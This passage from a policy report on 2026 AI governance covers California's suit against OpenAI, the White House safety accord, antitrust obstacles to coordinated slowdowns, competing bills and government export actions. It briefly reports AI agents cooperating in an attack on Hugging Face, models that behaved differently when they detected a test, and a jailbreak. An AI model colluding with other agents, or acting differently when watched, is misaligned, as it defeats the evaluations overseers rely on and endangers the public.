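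The same tools would be much less useful against a model whose weights anyone can download, because an export letter can't retrieve copies already downloaded. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

### California sues OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards and that the attack was a foreseeable result. California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI's foundation under the 2025 memorandum, so the state has two ways to put pressure on the company.

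In the dispute over what was foreseeable, the state can point out that staff had traced an alert to the agents two weeks before the attack and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", which fits either side's case because it suggests that the danger was serious, but also that the industry had not seen such an attack before. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable company would have expected isolated agents to cooperate against an outside target.

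A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages that no disclosure law covers, as Musk's case against OpenAI did. Here, such messages might show why nobody stopped the evaluation, a question the outside investigators couldn't fully examine. A settlement could keep most of them private.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of checks:

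1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

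The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The White House was considering whether to turn it into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept (IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026)).

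Its first layer applies to models during training, so it covers internal work as well as releases. The fourth layer would have the least effect at Meta and SpaceX, where the chief executive has enough votes to replace the directors on any committee. None of the layers gives anyone the authority to stop a developer, so a release could go ahead even if an auditor found a serious fault and the board's committee demanded a repair.

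The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. Its audits could still reduce the danger if they led companies to do more safety work.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Companies that wanted to add a speed limit to the accord would face a problem under US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most joint projects, but they usually condemn a plain agreement to produce less without considering its benefits. Safety isn't a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings.

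*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could cooperate, including joint safety tests, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Joint tests seem fairly safe under antitrust law because they needn't affect prices or what each company sells. A pause is riskier because it restricts output, and sharing development schedules to coordinate it could reveal commercially sensitive plans. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation. In 2024, federal agencies added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their general guidance on collaboration between competitors.

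On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers will probably struggle to prove this, because courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and competitors may lawfully reach the same view or copy one another's announcements. The subscribers would also have to show that they paid more or got a worse product as a result.

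Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, since companies can share test results now, but agreeing on a pace would be a real risk. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would protect companies only partially, because private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses.

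A law that set the pace of AI development would solve most of the antitrust problem with a joint slowdown. Companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another, and US courts generally protect competitors that lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to ask Congress for help with a joint slowdown, but it doesn't stop any company from slowing down alone.

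### Competing plans for a law

In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier developers, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company normally took four months to build each model and could do nothing useful while it waited, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to seven months. But it could continue much of its research with older models, so the actual delay would be shorter.

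On October 16, Politico published a weaker bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

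The word "imminent" could make the power almost useless. Even if a model had a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster in the next year, a judge might reasonably find that the disaster was not imminent. After the June letter, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). The leaked bill would have provided a fair process but set a very high standard of proof.

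| Proposal | Who checks the developer | Who could block a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | The government, including during training |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Center for American Progress | Not yet specified | The president, temporarily, with court review and perhaps a congressional override |
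| James Madison Institute | CAISI, if the company agrees | Nobody |

Evaluators inside a company could matter more than the exact extent of a government's blocking power, because a government can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. Gadinis (2026) considers monitoring Anthropic's weakest point. Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring misses some uses, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis notes that in corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. An evaluator working inside the company might learn of problems sooner, but would need secure pay and a legal duty to report to someone outside it. Amodei has promised to give evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it, so developers could test the idea now.

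David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Rules can favor large developers when compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. If compliance cost each developer $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace but 4% of the revenue of a company making $500 million. A law can largely avoid this disadvantage by exempting small companies, as SB 53 does for its main duties. An exemption works less well if a small company can build a dangerous model, such as by adapting one with published weights.

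The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power. The government's conduct in June supports that concern. But officials found a choke point in existing export law, so refusing to legislate doesn't remove the danger. A new statute could at least require officials to publish their reasons and defend them in court.

Others fear losing ground to China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases and exports threaten to slow US innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models. The 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 probably mattered little, since the best Chinese models were months behind. The loss of Fable could do more lasting damage, because foreign customers learned that Washington can cut them off overnight. They don't face that risk with a Chinese model they have already downloaded. Predictable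 rules would reduce that harm. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each new generation would be more serious, and the harm would depend on whether China agreed to something similar.

### Which powers governments have used

| Action in 2026 | Evidence the government made public | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export letter to Anthropic, June 12 | None known, though Bloomberg obtained the letter | Two models unavailable until July 1 |
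| Request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, June | None known | Limited release for 12 days |
| California's suit against OpenAI, November 16 | The state's allegations in court | Undecided |

The strongest government actions had the least published evidence to support them. No government has published the results of a test that led it to hold back a frontier model. The disclosure laws set clear duties and dates, but no frontier developer is known to have been fined under them. This could be because developers are complying, regulators have missed violations, or the laws require too little for regulators to catch anyone.

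The June actions showed that the US government can remove a frontier model from the market within days. To judge whether this prevented any harm, an outsider would still need to know how well the jailbreak worked, whether other available models offered attackers similar help, and how much harder the jailbreak became after Anthropic's changes. The 18 days of restrictions led Anthropic to promise stronger safeguards, but it might have fixed the problem just as quickly if officials had asked informally.

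Both cases also happened within a month, under one administration and in response to cyber risks. They provide little evidence of how officials would handle a model that could help make a biological weapon, or one that resisted its developer's control, and they don't show how often companies change their plans after a private conversation with a regulator. The government could publish a short notice after each restriction or formal request, with the date, the legal authority, a summary of the evidence and the changes the company made. The notice could omit the technical details of an attack and still let outsiders see whether the government treats competing developers alike.
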